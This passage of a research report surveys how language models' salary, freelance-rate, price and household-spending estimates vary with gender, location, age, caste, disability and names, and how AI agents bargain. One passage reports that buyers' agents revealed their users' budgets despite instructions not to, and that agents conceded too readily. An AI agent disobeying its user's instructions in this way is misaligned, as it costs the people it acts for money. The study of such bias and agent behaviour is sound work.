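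A similar defence applies to the other terms of employment. The models could be predicting what users want, if women on average care more about flexible work and men more about pay. Born and colleagues reply that the users had stated no such preference. Economists call it statistical discrimination to apply a group average to a person who has said nothing about her own wishes, even when the average is correct. A woman without children who wants to become an executive gets the same emphasis on parental leave as one who plans to work part-time.

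They also argue that preferences depend partly on circumstances, such as who is expected to care for children and how much flexible work harms a career. They cite research in which the difference between women's and men's preferences for family-friendly terms shrank when people were reminded of the long-term cost in pay. An assistant that treats past preferences as fixed may leave out the information that would change them.

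Advising women to ask for less can also help perpetuate the pay gap that the advice reflects. The first figure in a negotiation can act as an anchor, so a lower request may lead to a lower salary, and later raises are often percentages of that salary. If a woman starts $5,000 below a man and both get 3% annual raises, she will earn about $57,300 less in total over ten years. Her lower pay then becomes part of the data that employers, and perhaps later models, use to estimate what women earn.

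This calculation assumes that the whole $5,000 difference in advice becomes a difference in pay, but users may ignore the advice, and employers may have fixed salary bands. The studies analysed only what models recommended, not what users then requested or earned.

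## Do estimates change with location, age, caste or nationality?

Yes, and some of these details change an estimate far more than gender does. GPT-4o roughly doubled a freelancer's hourly rate when the profile listed the United States instead of the Philippines, and it set rates 46% higher for 60-year-olds than for 22-year-olds. Changing only a detail such as caste, religion or disability in Indian prompts changed nine models' figures by 20% on average, but the models did not always favor the same group.

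### Freelance rates run high

The freelancer study by Cohen and colleagues found large differences by location and age, but no gender gap. Its 60,000 profiles were the first 10,000 listed on an online platform in each of six fields: bookkeeping, full-stack development, virtual assistance, data analytics, graphic design and social media marketing. The researchers prompted eight models, all from 2024 and 2025, to base the hourly rate on the freelancer's services, skills, experience and location.

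All eight models priced the work above the freelancers' asking rates, which averaged $23.60 an hour. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average was the closest, at $30.72 (30% higher), and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was the furthest, at $45.77 (94% higher). The pattern held in all six fields and for both new and experienced workers.

These human rates are asking prices, and nobody knows what clients would have paid. Some freelancers may ask for little because they need their first reviews, in which case a higher figure could be a fair estimate of what the work is worth. But a freelancer who follows the advice and charges nearly twice the going rate may lose the job. Cohen and colleagues raise the same worry about hiring.

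GPT-4o's rates also exceeded the freelancers' own by a larger percentage where rates were low. Its average was 21% higher for US profiles ($71.12 against $58.76) and 54% higher for Philippine profiles ($19.07 against $12.41). US freelancers asked for 4.7 times as much as Philippine freelancers, but GPT-4o's average for US profiles was only 3.7 times its average for Philippine ones. The population estimates described earlier also understated large differences.

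### The same freelancer in another country

To isolate location, Cohen and colleagues took the 4,876 US profiles and 10,694 Philippine ones and changed only the stated location. Each profile appeared in seven versions, which gave the location as the US, the UK, the Philippines, India, Pakistan, Bangladesh or "not specified". These are GPT-4o's average hourly rates for the two main countries:

| Original profiles | Freelancers' own rate | GPT-4o, US location | GPT-4o, Philippine location |
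|---|---|---|---|
| US | $58.76 | $71.12 | $32.81 |
| Philippine | $12.41 | $39.40 | $19.07 |

Giving Philippine profiles a US location roughly doubled the rate (up 106.6%), and giving US profiles a Philippine location roughly halved it (down 53.9%). The effects went in the same direction in the other models, in all six fields and at both levels of experience.

The rest of the profile also affected GPT-4o's rates. When US and Philippine profiles were both given a US location, GPT-4o still set rates 80% higher for the US profiles, presumably because skills, services and experience differed. When the researchers left the location of US profiles unspecified, GPT-4o's rate was close to the freelancers' own asking rates and well above its rate for most named countries. Cohen and colleagues suggest that freelancers might therefore hide their location from such systems.

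GPT-4o also had to explain each rate. For one photo editor with more than 500 completed jobs, it recommended $35 an hour in the US and $25 in the Philippines. In explaining the Philippine rate, it mentioned "cost-effective labor" and advised a low rate to attract clients and build momentum on a new platform, which doesn't suit someone with that much experience. For the US, it used the same record to justify a rate above entry level.

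### Telling the model to ignore location

The standard prompt had told the models to consider location, so they were partly doing as instructed. Cohen and colleagues then tried two additions to the prompt. In one, they politely asked the model, in a single sentence, not to use the freelancer's location. In the other, a paragraph beginning with "IMPORTANT", they stated that location should not affect the rate in any way and told the model to price freelancers the same wherever they were.

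For the Philippine profiles, the polite sentence cut the gap between the two locations from 106.6% to 54.13%. The firm paragraph cut it to 24.73%. The wording of the instruction made a large difference, but the US version was still about a quarter higher even with an explicit order to charge the same.

With the polite sentence added, the gap narrowed mainly because the average rate with a Philippine location rose from $19.07 to $24.70, which is 99% above what those freelancers had asked. The average with a US location fell only slightly, from $39.40 to $38.12. The instruction reduced the counterfactual gap but increased the level error.

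### Is a location difference an error?

Actual pay for remote work depends on where the worker lives. *The International Price of Remote Work*, which uses data from a large job platform, finds that differences between workers' countries account for nearly a third of the variation in remote pay. These differences correlate with each country's income per head, and occupation, employer location and workers' observable characteristics don't explain that link. In *Global earnings disparities in remote platform work*, Lehdonvirta, Hjorth and colleagues attribute about 35% of the variation in pay rates on another major platform to workers' home countries. Cavallo (2022) adds that remote wages are more equal across countries than local wages, though the gaps remain large.

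A model that ignored location would therefore poorly predict what a given freelancer charges. But "the right hourly rate" can also mean what the work is worth to the client. Location arguably shouldn't affect that value, since a client who receives the same edited photographs has no obvious reason to care where the editor lives. The prompt used by Cohen and colleagues did not specify which meaning was intended.

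Even as a forecast, GPT-4o's doubling could be too large or too small, depending on whether US freelancers charge less or more than twice as much as Philippine freelancers with the same skills and experience. The study does not report that comparison. The raw averages differ by a factor of 4.7, but they describe different people doing different work.

*A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* compares countries by the compensation that five models accepted for an hour's delay. For two models, the compensation followed average income closely, with income explaining 82% of the variation between countries for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 84% for GLM-5.2. For the other three, income explained between 24% and 39%.

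The study also fitted a line relating each model's answers to GDP per head, adjusted for local prices, and counted the countries above it. On average across the five models, 65% of countries in Oceania were above the line, compared with about half in Europe and Africa, 28% in Asia and 24% in South America. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 put none of the 12 South American countries above it. A model's answers can therefore track income well overall and still be low for a whole region. Part of the shortfall may come from the comparison itself, because the GDP figures were adjusted for local prices but the offers were in unadjusted US dollars. The study does not judge whether it is fairer to pay everyone the same or to pay according to local income, and notes that there is no consensus.

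An accurate forecast can still do harm if people use it to set prices. Cohen and colleagues expect pay for remote work to become more uniform as location matters less to the quality of the work, unless freelancers base their rates on models that suggest different rates for different countries. In their *Harvard Business Review* article *What Happens When AI Sets Wages* (2025), they warn that AI systems that set wages could widen global inequality.

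### Mexican workers in a 2023 study

Nationality can also change an estimate when all the workers would be in the same country. In *The Unequal Opportunities of Large Language Models*, Salinas, Shah and colleagues (2023) asked two early models to suggest jobs, with their average pay, for a friend in the United States who had lost a job and might have to return to a named country. They tried 19 countries, with male and female pronouns.

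ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, gave median salaries of about $30,000 for Mexican men and $29,000 for Mexican women, compared with $85,000 to $106,000 for the other 18 nationalities. The gap was smaller for Meta's LLaMA, which gave medians of $45,000 for Mexican men, $43,000 for Mexican women, and $50,000 to $80,000 for the other nationalities.

Most of ChatGPT's gap probably came from the jobs it suggested rather than the pay it estimated for them. Software and engineering jobs appeared in less than 15% of its answers for Mexicans in all three versions of the prompt, but in over 90% for every other nationality in two of them. When the prompt named no country, ChatGPT's medians were also low, at $33,000 for men and $45,000 for women. That prompt differed from the others in more than the missing country name, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that a change in wording could easily move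 these figures.

Both models are long out of date. In a newer dataset by Potipiti (2026), *LLM bias in salary recommendations across gender, age, and nationality*, models propose a salary for every combination of an invented candidate and an invented job. The dataset could therefore be used to separate differences in proposed pay from differences in the choice of job, but no analysis of it seems to have been published yet.

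### Age, or experience?

For the age test, Cohen and colleagues first had ChatGPT remove every reference to age and length of experience from the 60,000 profiles. They then opened each profile with a sentence that gave the freelancer's age as 22, 37 or 60. GPT-4o's average rates were $25.21, $34.07 and $36.80, so the oldest freelancers got 45.97% more than the youngest. (The paper also prints $26.29 and $35.36 for the youngest and oldest, but these would make the difference 34.5% and do not fit its stated percentage.)

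Instructions to ignore age had little effect on the difference, which was 46.91% after a polite request and 42.64% after a firm paragraph like the one about location.

Cohen and colleagues suspect that the age effect is deeply rooted in what the models learned in training, but the way they prepared the profiles suggests a simpler reason. They still told the model to price by experience after removing all other evidence of it, so age was the best clue left, since a 22-year-old cannot have 15 years of experience. The rates fit this explanation. They rise by 35% between ages 22 and 37 and by only 8% between 37 and 60, much as pay often rises quickly early in a career and then levels off.

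This would also explain why the model followed the instruction to ignore location more readily than the one to ignore age. It could still estimate a rate from the freelancer's skills without considering location, but ignoring age left it with almost no information about experience, which it had been told to consider.

Keeping the details of experience in the profiles would help distinguish the two explanations. Two freelancers aged 37 and 60, each with ten years in the field, should get the same rate if the model uses age only as a proxy for experience, and different rates if age itself affects the model's estimate. The study did not run this test. Real profiles usually mention experience, so adding an age to one would probably change the rate by less than 46%.

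### Caste, disability and home town in India

Most tests of this kind use American categories. *RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026) is a test built for India, with 39,150 prompts. It covers 87 ways of identifying a person: 30 regional identities, 24 castes or caste categories, 12 religious groups, 11 statements about disability, five genders and five kinds of place, from a large "Tier 1" city to a village. Half of the prompts are in English and half in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English that many Indians use online.

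Each prompt opens with an identifying statement, such as "I am from a village", followed by a fixed description and a question. The user is a computer science graduate asking what starting salary to expect, a software engineer asking about a raise or a counter-offer, or a freelance developer asking what to charge. In some of the freelance prompts, the identifying statement describes the client instead. The descriptions vary in quality. For example, the graduates come from six engineering colleges and have high, middling or low grades. Nine models had to answer with a single number, with randomness set to the minimum and, where possible, reasoning switched off.

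Nair and colleagues used three measures. For two prompts that are identical except for the identifier, the relative gap between the answers a and b is

gap = 100 × |a − b| / ((a + b) / 2)

The mean relative gap averages this over all such pairs. The researchers also counted the share of pairs with a gap above 10%.

Both measures ignore direction, so the third, Kendall's W, captures whether the same identifiers keep coming out on top. For one description and one wording of the question, the researchers ranked all the identifiers in a category, such as the 12 religious groups, by the figures they received. They repeated this for every description and wording. With m rankings of n identifiers,

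W = 12 × S / (m² × (n³ − n))

Here S measures how much the identifiers differ in their total ranks, where an identifier's total is the sum of its ranks across all the rankings. S is the sum of the squared differences between each total and the average total. W is 1 if every ranking is the same and close to 0 if the order is random.

Suppose a model recommends ₹1,100,000 to a graduate from a city and ₹900,000 to an otherwise identical graduate from a village, in every prompt. The mean gap is 20% and W is 1. If the village graduate instead gets the higher figure in half of the prompts, the mean gap is still 20%, because the formula ignores the sign of the difference, but W is 0 and neither graduate does better on average. The gap can therefore be large merely because a model's answers vary widely when any word in the prompt changes, a problem discussed in the section on audits.

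The results for the nine models were:

| Model | Mean gap, both languages | Gaps above 10%, English | Kendall's W, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.1% | 25.2% | 0.270 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.8% | 19.3% | 0.273 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.0% | 32.0% | 0.274 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 13.5% | 27.1% | 0.207 |
| GLM 5.1 | 18.5% | 43.2% | 0.192 |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.0% | 52.3% | 0.205 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28.5% | 64.3% | 0.181 |
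| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.7% | 49.0% | 0.108 |
| Sarvam 105B | 37.9% | 77.5% | 0.115 |

The average gap across the nine models is 20.2%. Sarvam 105B, the only model developed in India, had the largest gaps, but its rankings were among the least consistent. Its rankings under different wordings of the same English question had a correlation of −0.08, compared with about 0.6 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Opus 4.7's gaps were less than a third as large as Sarvam's, but its rankings were more stable, especially in Hinglish (W = 0.344), so its gaps are more likely to affect the same people each time.

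Claude Haiku 4.5's results show why it helps to report the share of large gaps as well as the mean. Its mean gap in English was 14.3%, but fewer than a fifth of its English pairs differed by more than 10%. Those pairs must have differed by at least 32% on average. Most people would get almost the same answer from the model whatever they said about themselves, but a few would get a very different one.

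The 20.2% does not mean that pay differed by a fifth, because more than a third of the prompts ask for a percentage raise. If a model suggests a 10% raise for one engineer and 12% for another on the same salary, the relative gap between the raises is 18%, but the resulting salaries would differ by less than 2%.

### Which groups lose out consistently?

The size of the gaps depended far more on the model than on the kind of identifier. Averaged over the nine models, the English results were:

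| Identifier | Mean gap | Kendall's W |
|---|---|---|
| City or village | 22.0% | 0.33 |
| Disability | 20.7% | 0.23 |
| Religion | 20.1% | 0.15 |
| Gender | 20.1% | 0.15 |
| Region | 20.0% | 0.18 |
| Caste | 19.3% | 0.17 |

The mean gap was about the same for all six attributes, but the ranking of places was about twice as consistent as the rankings of castes, religions or genders, as measured by Kendall's W.

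Nair and colleagues also compared selected pairs of identifiers to see which one got the higher figure. The clearest result was that several models, in several of the tasks, gave higher figures to people who said they had no disability than to people who said they had an intellectual disability, even when their degree, grades or work record was the same. In the freelance prompts, models often recommended charging a client from a Tier 1 city more than a client from a village. The researchers do not highlight a similarly consistent gap between Brahmins, traditionally the highest caste, and Dalits, who have historically faced exclusion as "untouchables". For Sarvam 105B, the order of the castes was statistically indistinguishable from chance in both languages.

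So caste may have less effect on the models' estimates, or its effect may differ from task to task. *Before a Human Reads the Name* finds a similar pattern in résumé tests in the United States, where differences in estimated salaries by race are less consistent across models than the gap between women and men.

Local pay differences are a weaker justification here than they were for freelancers, because "I am from a village" states where a graduate comes from, not where the job is. Employers recruit these graduates on campus, so two students with the same grade from the same college would be applying for the same posts. A home town may still predict pay, through accent, contacts or employers' prejudice, but a model that lowers its figure for those reasons is passing on a disadvantage rather than adjusting for cheaper rent.

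The effect of language varied by model. DeepSeek V3.2's mean gap rose from 26.7% in English to 38.7% in Hinglish, while Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 14.3% to 9.3%. The order of places was fairly similar in the two languages, but the order of religions was less so.

All of these prompts state the user's identity explicitly, but few people mention their caste when they ask about salary. A model may reasonably treat this as a sign that the user thinks caste is relevant. In real conversations, caste or religion is more likely to be revealed by a surname, which the test does not cover. The test also covers only technology jobs.

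### Asking for fairness

Nair and colleagues repeated the starting-salary questions with this sentence added to the models' instructions: "Please ensure your response is fair and unbiased." In English, Sarvam 105B's mean gap fell from 46.8% to 34.9%. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 also improved clearly, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose gaps were already small, improved a little. DeepSeek V3.2 hardly changed in English but improved in Hinglish. GLM 5.1's gaps grew in both languages.

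Since this test measured only the mean gap, a smaller gap could mean that a model treated groups more equally or just that its answers varied less. The sentence is much vaguer than the instructions in the freelancer study, which specified the detail to ignore and, in the firm version, required the same price. Nobody seems to have tried an equally specific instruction about caste, disability or a home town.

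## What happens when the estimates are used in hiring and negotiation?

A distorted estimate changes someone's pay, or the price of their car, only if a person or a program acts on it. The hiring evidence consists of recommendations that no employer carried out. Evidence about final prices comes mainly from experiments with AI agents, programs that bargain on a person's behalf. In those experiments, people with weaker models got worse prices, and in one experiment they didn't seem to notice.

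### Hired more often, offered less

In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave seven models the role of a hiring manager. The models were Llama 2 in three sizes, Mistral 7B, Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They date from 2023 and early 2024, as the paper grew out of a 2024 thesis.

The researchers used 120 real, anonymous résumés, five from each of 24 fields. In one experiment, each résumé appeared under 25 common women's names and 25 common men's names. In the other, it appeared under 25 gender-neutral names followed by she/her, he/him or they/them. The researchers asked the models three separate questions about each candidate: how qualified the person was from 1 to 10, whether to hire them for one of a limited number of places, and how much total annual compensation to offer.

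Across all models, women were 14.46% more likely to be hired than men with the same résumé, and they generally got higher scores for their qualifications. Yet every model except GPT-4 and Gemini, five of the seven, offered women less pay on average. The pay gap was less than 3 cents on the dollar across all fields combined. The largest gap in any field was in consulting, where Mistral offered women 89 cents for every dollar it offered men.

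Women had a higher hiring rate than men but received lower pay recommendations. The model received each question separately, so the higher hiring rate did not cause the lower recommendations.

As a rough illustration of the combined effect, suppose a model hires half of the men and offers them $100,000 a year. If it hires women 14.46% more often and offers them 3% less, a woman has a 57.2% chance of an offer of $97,000. Her expected pay from applying is about $55,500, compared with $50,000 for a man. Women gain on average, but a woman whom the model would have hired anyway loses $3,000 a year. An auditor who tested only hiring or only pay would reach the wrong conclusion about the other.

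Gerszberg and colleagues note that the models' pay gap is smaller than the national one, in which US women in full-time work earn 84 cents for every dollar men earn. But the national figure compares women and men in different jobs with different experience, whereas the models offered different pay for the same résumé.

The hiring result also depended heavily on the prompt. With the plain prompt, the difference in hiring between candidates with women's names and those with men's names was statistically significant for two of the six models tested. When the prompt also told the models to uphold the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion by evaluating everyone fairly, the difference was significant for five of the six. This instruction was meant to make the models fairer, but it seems to have made them treat women and men less equally. Asking the models for a reason cut the number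 of candidates hired by between 15% and 40%.

Other tests of whom models would hire have produced conflicting results. For *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) used 332,044 real job adverts to ask several mid-sized open models whether a man or an equally qualified woman should get an interview. Most of the models tended to favour men, especially for better-paid jobs. Fewer women would then be interviewed for the best-paid jobs, which would lower women's pay even if men and women were offered the same salary for the same job.

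Those models chose directly between a man and a woman, whereas the models in the résumé study judged one candidate at a time. That difference in method can't be the whole explanation. *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin*, the 2024 study of names mentioned earlier, also had GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 choose directly, picking one of eight equally qualified candidates for each of 40 occupations. GPT-3.5 chose white women's names most often in 28 occupations, and Llama 3 did so in 26.

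Black men also fared better in salary recommendations than in hiring. GPT-3.5 chose Black men's names most often in only one occupation, and Llama 3 did so in only two. But when the same models recommended salaries for candidates with biographies, each offered Black men more than White men in 16 of 28 occupations and less in only one or two.

In that study, changing the candidate's name shifted salary offers by up to 5% between groups defined by race and gender. The median offers to women and men were nearly identical, but a median may not reflect a small gap. If a model offers both sexes $70,000 in most runs but offers women $65,000 slightly more often than men, the medians are equal and the women's average is lower. The average gap between women and men was about 1% or less, compared with 13% in US earnings data for the same occupations. The earnings data compare different people, so a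 narrower gap between candidates who differ only in name doesn't show that the models were fairer than employers.

### What to offer a named seller

Names can also affect the price a model recommends for a purchase. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025), in *What's in a Name?*, mainly tested a version of GPT-4 from November 2023. They asked what opening offer a user should make to a named person selling a bicycle, a car or a house. They used 40 names that Americans strongly associate with Black or White women or men, and ran each prompt 100 times per name.

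Each prompt came in three versions. The low-detail version named only the kind of item. The high-detail version described it, for example as a 2015 Honda Accord. The numeric version added an outside valuation, such as $15,000 from Kelley Blue Book, a US guide to used-car prices. These are the average offers:

| Item and version | Black women | White women | Black men | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
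| Bicycle, low detail | $61 | $81 | $86 | $226 |
| Bicycle, high detail | $336 | $332 | $340 | $351 |
| Bicycle, valued at $500 | $393 | $394 | $394 | $396 |
| Car, low detail | $16,444 | $18,270 | $16,375 | $19,165 |
| Car, high detail | $8,202 | $7,990 | $8,149 | $8,408 |
| Car, valued at $15,000 | $12,372 | $12,447 | $12,258 | $12,475 |
| House, low detail | $319,690 | $336,275 | $383,590 | $360,700 |
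| House, high detail | $280,685 | $308,720 | $270,735 | $296,336 |
| House, valued at $500,000 | $449,450 | $449,600 | $449,375 | $449,750 |

When the prompt gave no details about the bicycle, the model's average offer to a White man was nearly four times its average offer to a Black woman. The model had only the name to base its offer on, so it may have associated different names with different bicycles. Adding a description of the bicycle removed most of the gap.

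For houses, adding a description widened the gap. The low-detail offers were similar, at about $352,000 for Black sellers and $348,000 for White sellers. When the prompt described a three-bedroom house in Austin, Texas, the offers fell to about $276,000 for Black sellers and $303,000 for White sellers. Salinas and colleagues found that some of the answers were based on the assumption that the White seller lived in a more expensive neighbourhood. This assumption was possible because the prompt gave the city but not the neighbourhood.

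These gaps usually harm someone other than the user. A woman who follows low salary advice harms her own position, but a buyer who follows a low price recommendation may get a bargain at the seller's expense. The seller never sees the prompt, and the buyer has little reason to complain about a low estimate.

### A supplied number closes the gap and sets the offer

In the numeric versions, the gaps nearly vanished. The same thing happened when the user was an employer who wanted to know what salary to offer a named candidate. For a security guard at a convenience store, GPT-4o, a later model in the same study, gave these averages:

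| Version | Lowest group average | Highest group average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job only | $34,740 | $35,134 | $394 |
| With years of experience | $34,982 | $35,489 | $507 |
| With previous salary of $42,397 | $44,846 | $44,933 | $87 |

Including the previous salary reduced the difference between groups by about $400, but it raised every group's offer by almost $10,000. GPT-4's offers rose even more, from about $28,000 to about $44,000. The models were now adding a little to the supplied figure, about 6% in GPT-4o's case, rather than estimating what a security guard earns.

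This is anchoring, in which a first number pulls later judgements towards itself. Every candidate gets the same anchor, so the name has little effect. But the anchor now determines the offer, so any mistake or unfairness in it carries over into the offer. The house offers were almost exactly 90% of the supplied valuation, so a valuation that was $50,000 too high would probably have raised them by about $45,000.

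Previous salaries are a risky anchor because they can differ between equally qualified people. Suppose a woman earned $38,000 in her last job and an equally qualified man earned $42,000. An offer 6% above previous pay gives her $40,280 and him $44,520, a difference of $4,240. A matched-prompt audit that changed only the name would find no gap, because it would hold the previous salary fixed.

The supplied number must also nearly determine the answer. GPT-4 gave Black and White candidates for a city council seat the same 43% chance of winning when the prompt described their background. When the prompt added that the candidate had raised $300,000, its average estimate was 45% for Black candidates and 52% for White ones. The amount raised doesn't determine the chance of winning, and the model seems to have treated the same sum differently depending on the name. The section on corrections covers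 whether supplying a reference works as a general remedy.

Adding non-numeric detail to the prompt sometimes widened salary gaps. GPT-4's average offer to a lawyer was $3,638 higher for men than for women when the prompt named only the job, and $5,235 higher when it added experience. When the prompt gave a previous salary of $128,000, the average offer was $605 higher for women.

### When AI agents do the bargaining

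An agent's estimate affects a negotiation more directly than a recommendation does because the agent makes the offer itself. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out that firms could use agents to bargain with suppliers that are not worth a human negotiator's time. Any consistent error would then affect all the resulting contracts.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain with one another over real products (electronics, vehicles and property). Both agents knew the retail price. The seller's agent also knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a budget. Newer models have since replaced these, and the sales were simulated, but the experiment measured agreed prices and not just advice.

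The baseline was a set of deals in which DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models, bargained against itself. Weaker models paid about 1% to 2% more than in those deals when they bought from DeepSeek-R1, and received about 7% to 14% less when they sold to it. These averages cover the 39 negotiations that every pairing completed. The average price was about $1.4 million, so property must account for most of the total, and the percentages may not hold for a phone or a car.

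The buyer's budget could also become an anchor. Some sellers' agents asked early on how much the buyer could spend, and many buyers' agents told them, despite instructions not to reveal the budget unless necessary. The sellers' agents then moved their offers towards the budget, even when it was above the retail price. For example, if a laptop retails at $1,000 and the buyer's agent reveals a budget of $1,200, the seller's agent might ask for $1,150. Some buyers' agents accepted such offers, but the stronger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1, did not. Across all models, however, the average discount varied by almost 9 percentage points depending on the budget. A user who states a generous budget may therefore pay more.

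Wholesale costs are often not public, so Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o estimate them for their experiment. Errors in these estimates matter because the seller's agent must not sell below the estimated cost. If an item costs $600 but the estimate is $700, the agent is supposed to reject a $650 offer that would have earned its user $50.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents based on the company's Claude models traded personal belongings on behalf of 69 of its employees. Each employee had a budget of $100, and the items included a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. The agents first interviewed the employees about what to buy and sell and at what price, then bargained without further human involvement.

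Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are about 13% and 12% of the average price of $20.05.

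The people with the weaker agent apparently did not notice. Participants rated Haiku's deals at 4.06 and Opus's at 4.05 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. However, they were judging hypothetical trades. The employees exchanged goods based on only one run, in which every agent used Opus, so nobody lost money by having a weaker agent. Opus may have picked more promising trades, which would make its bargaining look better than it was.

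Instructions to bargain hard had no significant effect in Project Deal, but a larger experiment suggests that instructions can matter a great deal. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra asked participants to write instructions for agents that would buy and sell a used Toyota Camry. The seller could sell elsewhere for $18,000 and the buyer could buy elsewhere for $22,000, which left $4,000 to divide. Participants could test their instructions as often as they liked and earned more if their agents did well.

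The agents' results varied at least as much as those of people who bargained for themselves. In his slides on the study, Imas reports that individual characteristics explained about 17% of the variation, and numerical representations of the instructions explained 63%. Better models made little difference. The agents had no information about who had written their instructions, yet the writer's gender helped predict the outcome, sometimes in the opposite direction from negotiations between people. Removing names from the prompt would not remove this kind of gap, because the gap comes from how people write.

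The two experiments thus produced different results on how much instructions and models matter. Participants in the car experiment wrote and tested whole strategies, whereas Anthropic only sorted short interviews by whether the person had asked for aggressive bargaining. That could explain why instructions mattered more for the car. A better model may also have had less opportunity to use its skill with a single car and a narrow range of sensible prices than in a market with more than 500 listed items.

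Agents may also concede too readily. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compares people and language models in a game where players trade coloured chips, and finds that the models tend to make cautious offers that concede to the other side. Such offers produce agreements, but the terms may not be good for the user.

### From advice to pay

Many people prefer to make the final decision themselves. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), an experiment on bargaining among several parties, 44% of participants preferred an AI adviser and only 19% preferred an agent that bargained for them, although the agent produced the largest gains. When people use an adviser, the effect of a distorted estimate depends on whether they follow it and how much it changes the final figure.

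In the housing experiment described earlier, people moved their prices towards GPT-4o's estimates. The experiment involved no real sales, so any effect on sale prices has to be inferred, as does any effect of salary advice on actual pay.

The effect of an opening figure on a settlement can be written as

pull = change in the final figure / change in the opening figure

A pull of 0 means the opening figure has no effect, and a pull of 1 means any change in the opening figure changes the final figure by the same amount. If the two sides settle halfway between their opening figures, the pull is 0.5. Suppose an employer offers $90,000. A candidate who asks for $110,000 ends up with $100,000, and one who asks for $100,000 ends up with $95,000, so asking for $10,000 less costs the candidate $5,000 a year.

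Agents sometimes split the difference. In Project Deal, one seller's agent asked $75 for a folding bicycle, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they agreed on $65. In the car experiment, many outcomes divided the $4,000 equally. But the average pull may be lower than the 0.5 that an even split implies. Sellers in Project Deal who wanted aggressive bargaining asked about $26 more than other sellers and sold their items for about $6 more, which implies a pull of roughly 0.23. This estimate is rough because people may ask more for better items. Salary negotiations between people could also work differently.

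Percentage raises then widen the difference. If g is the initial difference in salary, r the annual raise and n the number of years, the total loss is

g × ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1) / r

For the woman in the earlier example, who starts $5,000 below a man and gets 3% raises, $7,300 of the ten-year loss of about $57,300 is due to the raises. If only part of a $5,000 difference in advice reaches her pay, or if the difference doesn't last, she loses much less:

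- **She follows the advice and the pull is 0.5:** about $28,700
- **She follows the advice and the pull is 0.23:** about $13,200
- **The whole difference reaches her pay, but disappears when she changes jobs after three years:** about $15,500

If the pull is 0.5, the smallest and largest gaps that Born and colleagues found in negotiation advice would amount to ten-year losses of about $9,100 and $91,200. These losses are calculated from the advice, not measured.

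By her third year, she would be earning about $5,300 less than the man. Changing jobs would end the difference only if the new employer ignored her previous pay. If the employer put both salaries into a prompt like the one for the security guard, and the model again added 6%, her offer would be about $5,600 lower than his.

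## Can the estimates be trusted in policy analysis?

The estimates cannot be trusted in policy analysis without real data to check them against. The best current models predict household behaviour somewhat better than a forecast of no change, but they exaggerate people's reactions to some events and almost entirely miss other changes. Policy analysts usually add up or compare thousands of estimates, so errors in the same direction accumulate, and an analyst can mistake them for the effect of a policy.

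### Predicting what households will do

*HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 models on 32 prediction tasks built from six US household surveys, including the Current Population Survey. The tasks cover spending, income, work, housing and expectations about the economy. Each prompt describes the national economy and a real household, usually with its recent history, and the model must predict an outcome that the household reported. In 14 tasks, the prompt adds a policy, a shock or a hypothetical change, such as a stimulus payment or a job loss.

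For tasks with numerical answers, the researchers compared each model with a no-change forecast, which repeats the household's latest figure or assumes that the household doesn't react to the policy:

relative error = sum of |prediction − actual figure| / sum of |no-change forecast − actual figure|

A score below 1 means the model's forecast was more accurate than the no-change forecast. Suppose a household's quarterly spending rises from $4,500 to $5,000. The no-change forecast is off by $500. A model that predicts $4,560 is off by $440, so its score is 440/500, or 0.88.

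That is about what the best language model achieved. Over all 18 numerical tasks, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 0.878, an error 12.2% smaller than that of the no-change forecast. XGBoost, a conventional machine-learning program that the researchers trained separately on each task, cut the error by about 19%. The table splits the scores by type of task:

| Method | Ordinary tasks | Policy and shock tasks |
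|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.14 | 1.43 |

The models had probably not memorized the answers. Huang and colleagues also tested them on survey data released after most of the models' training had ended and found no large, consistent drop in accuracy on the numerical tasks.

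XGBoost's lead on policy tasks is less useful than it looks, because it was trained on other households' responses to the same policies. Nobody has such data for a new kind of tax credit or unemployment benefit, but a language model can make a prediction from a description alone. This is the best argument for using language models in policy analysis, and it makes the direction of their errors on policy tasks especially important.

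### How much of a tax cut would people spend?

The New York Fed's Survey of Consumer Expectations asks people how they would split a permanent 10% rise in their household's income among spending or donating, saving or investing, and paying off debt. The median household would spend or donate 5% of the rise, but Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra predicted 30% to 40%. For a household with an income of $80,000, the rise is $8,000, so the median household would spend or donate $400, compared with the $2,400 to $3,200 the models predicted.

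Suppose a government uses such a model to forecast the effect of a $100 billion tax cut. If households spend 5% of the money, spending rises by $5 billion at first. With the models' figures, it rises by $30 billion to $40 billion. The error then grows, because one household's spending is another's income. In the simplest textbook model, which ignores imports, further taxes and changes in interest rates, households spend a share c of each extra dollar, and

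total extra spending = tax cut × c / (1 − c)

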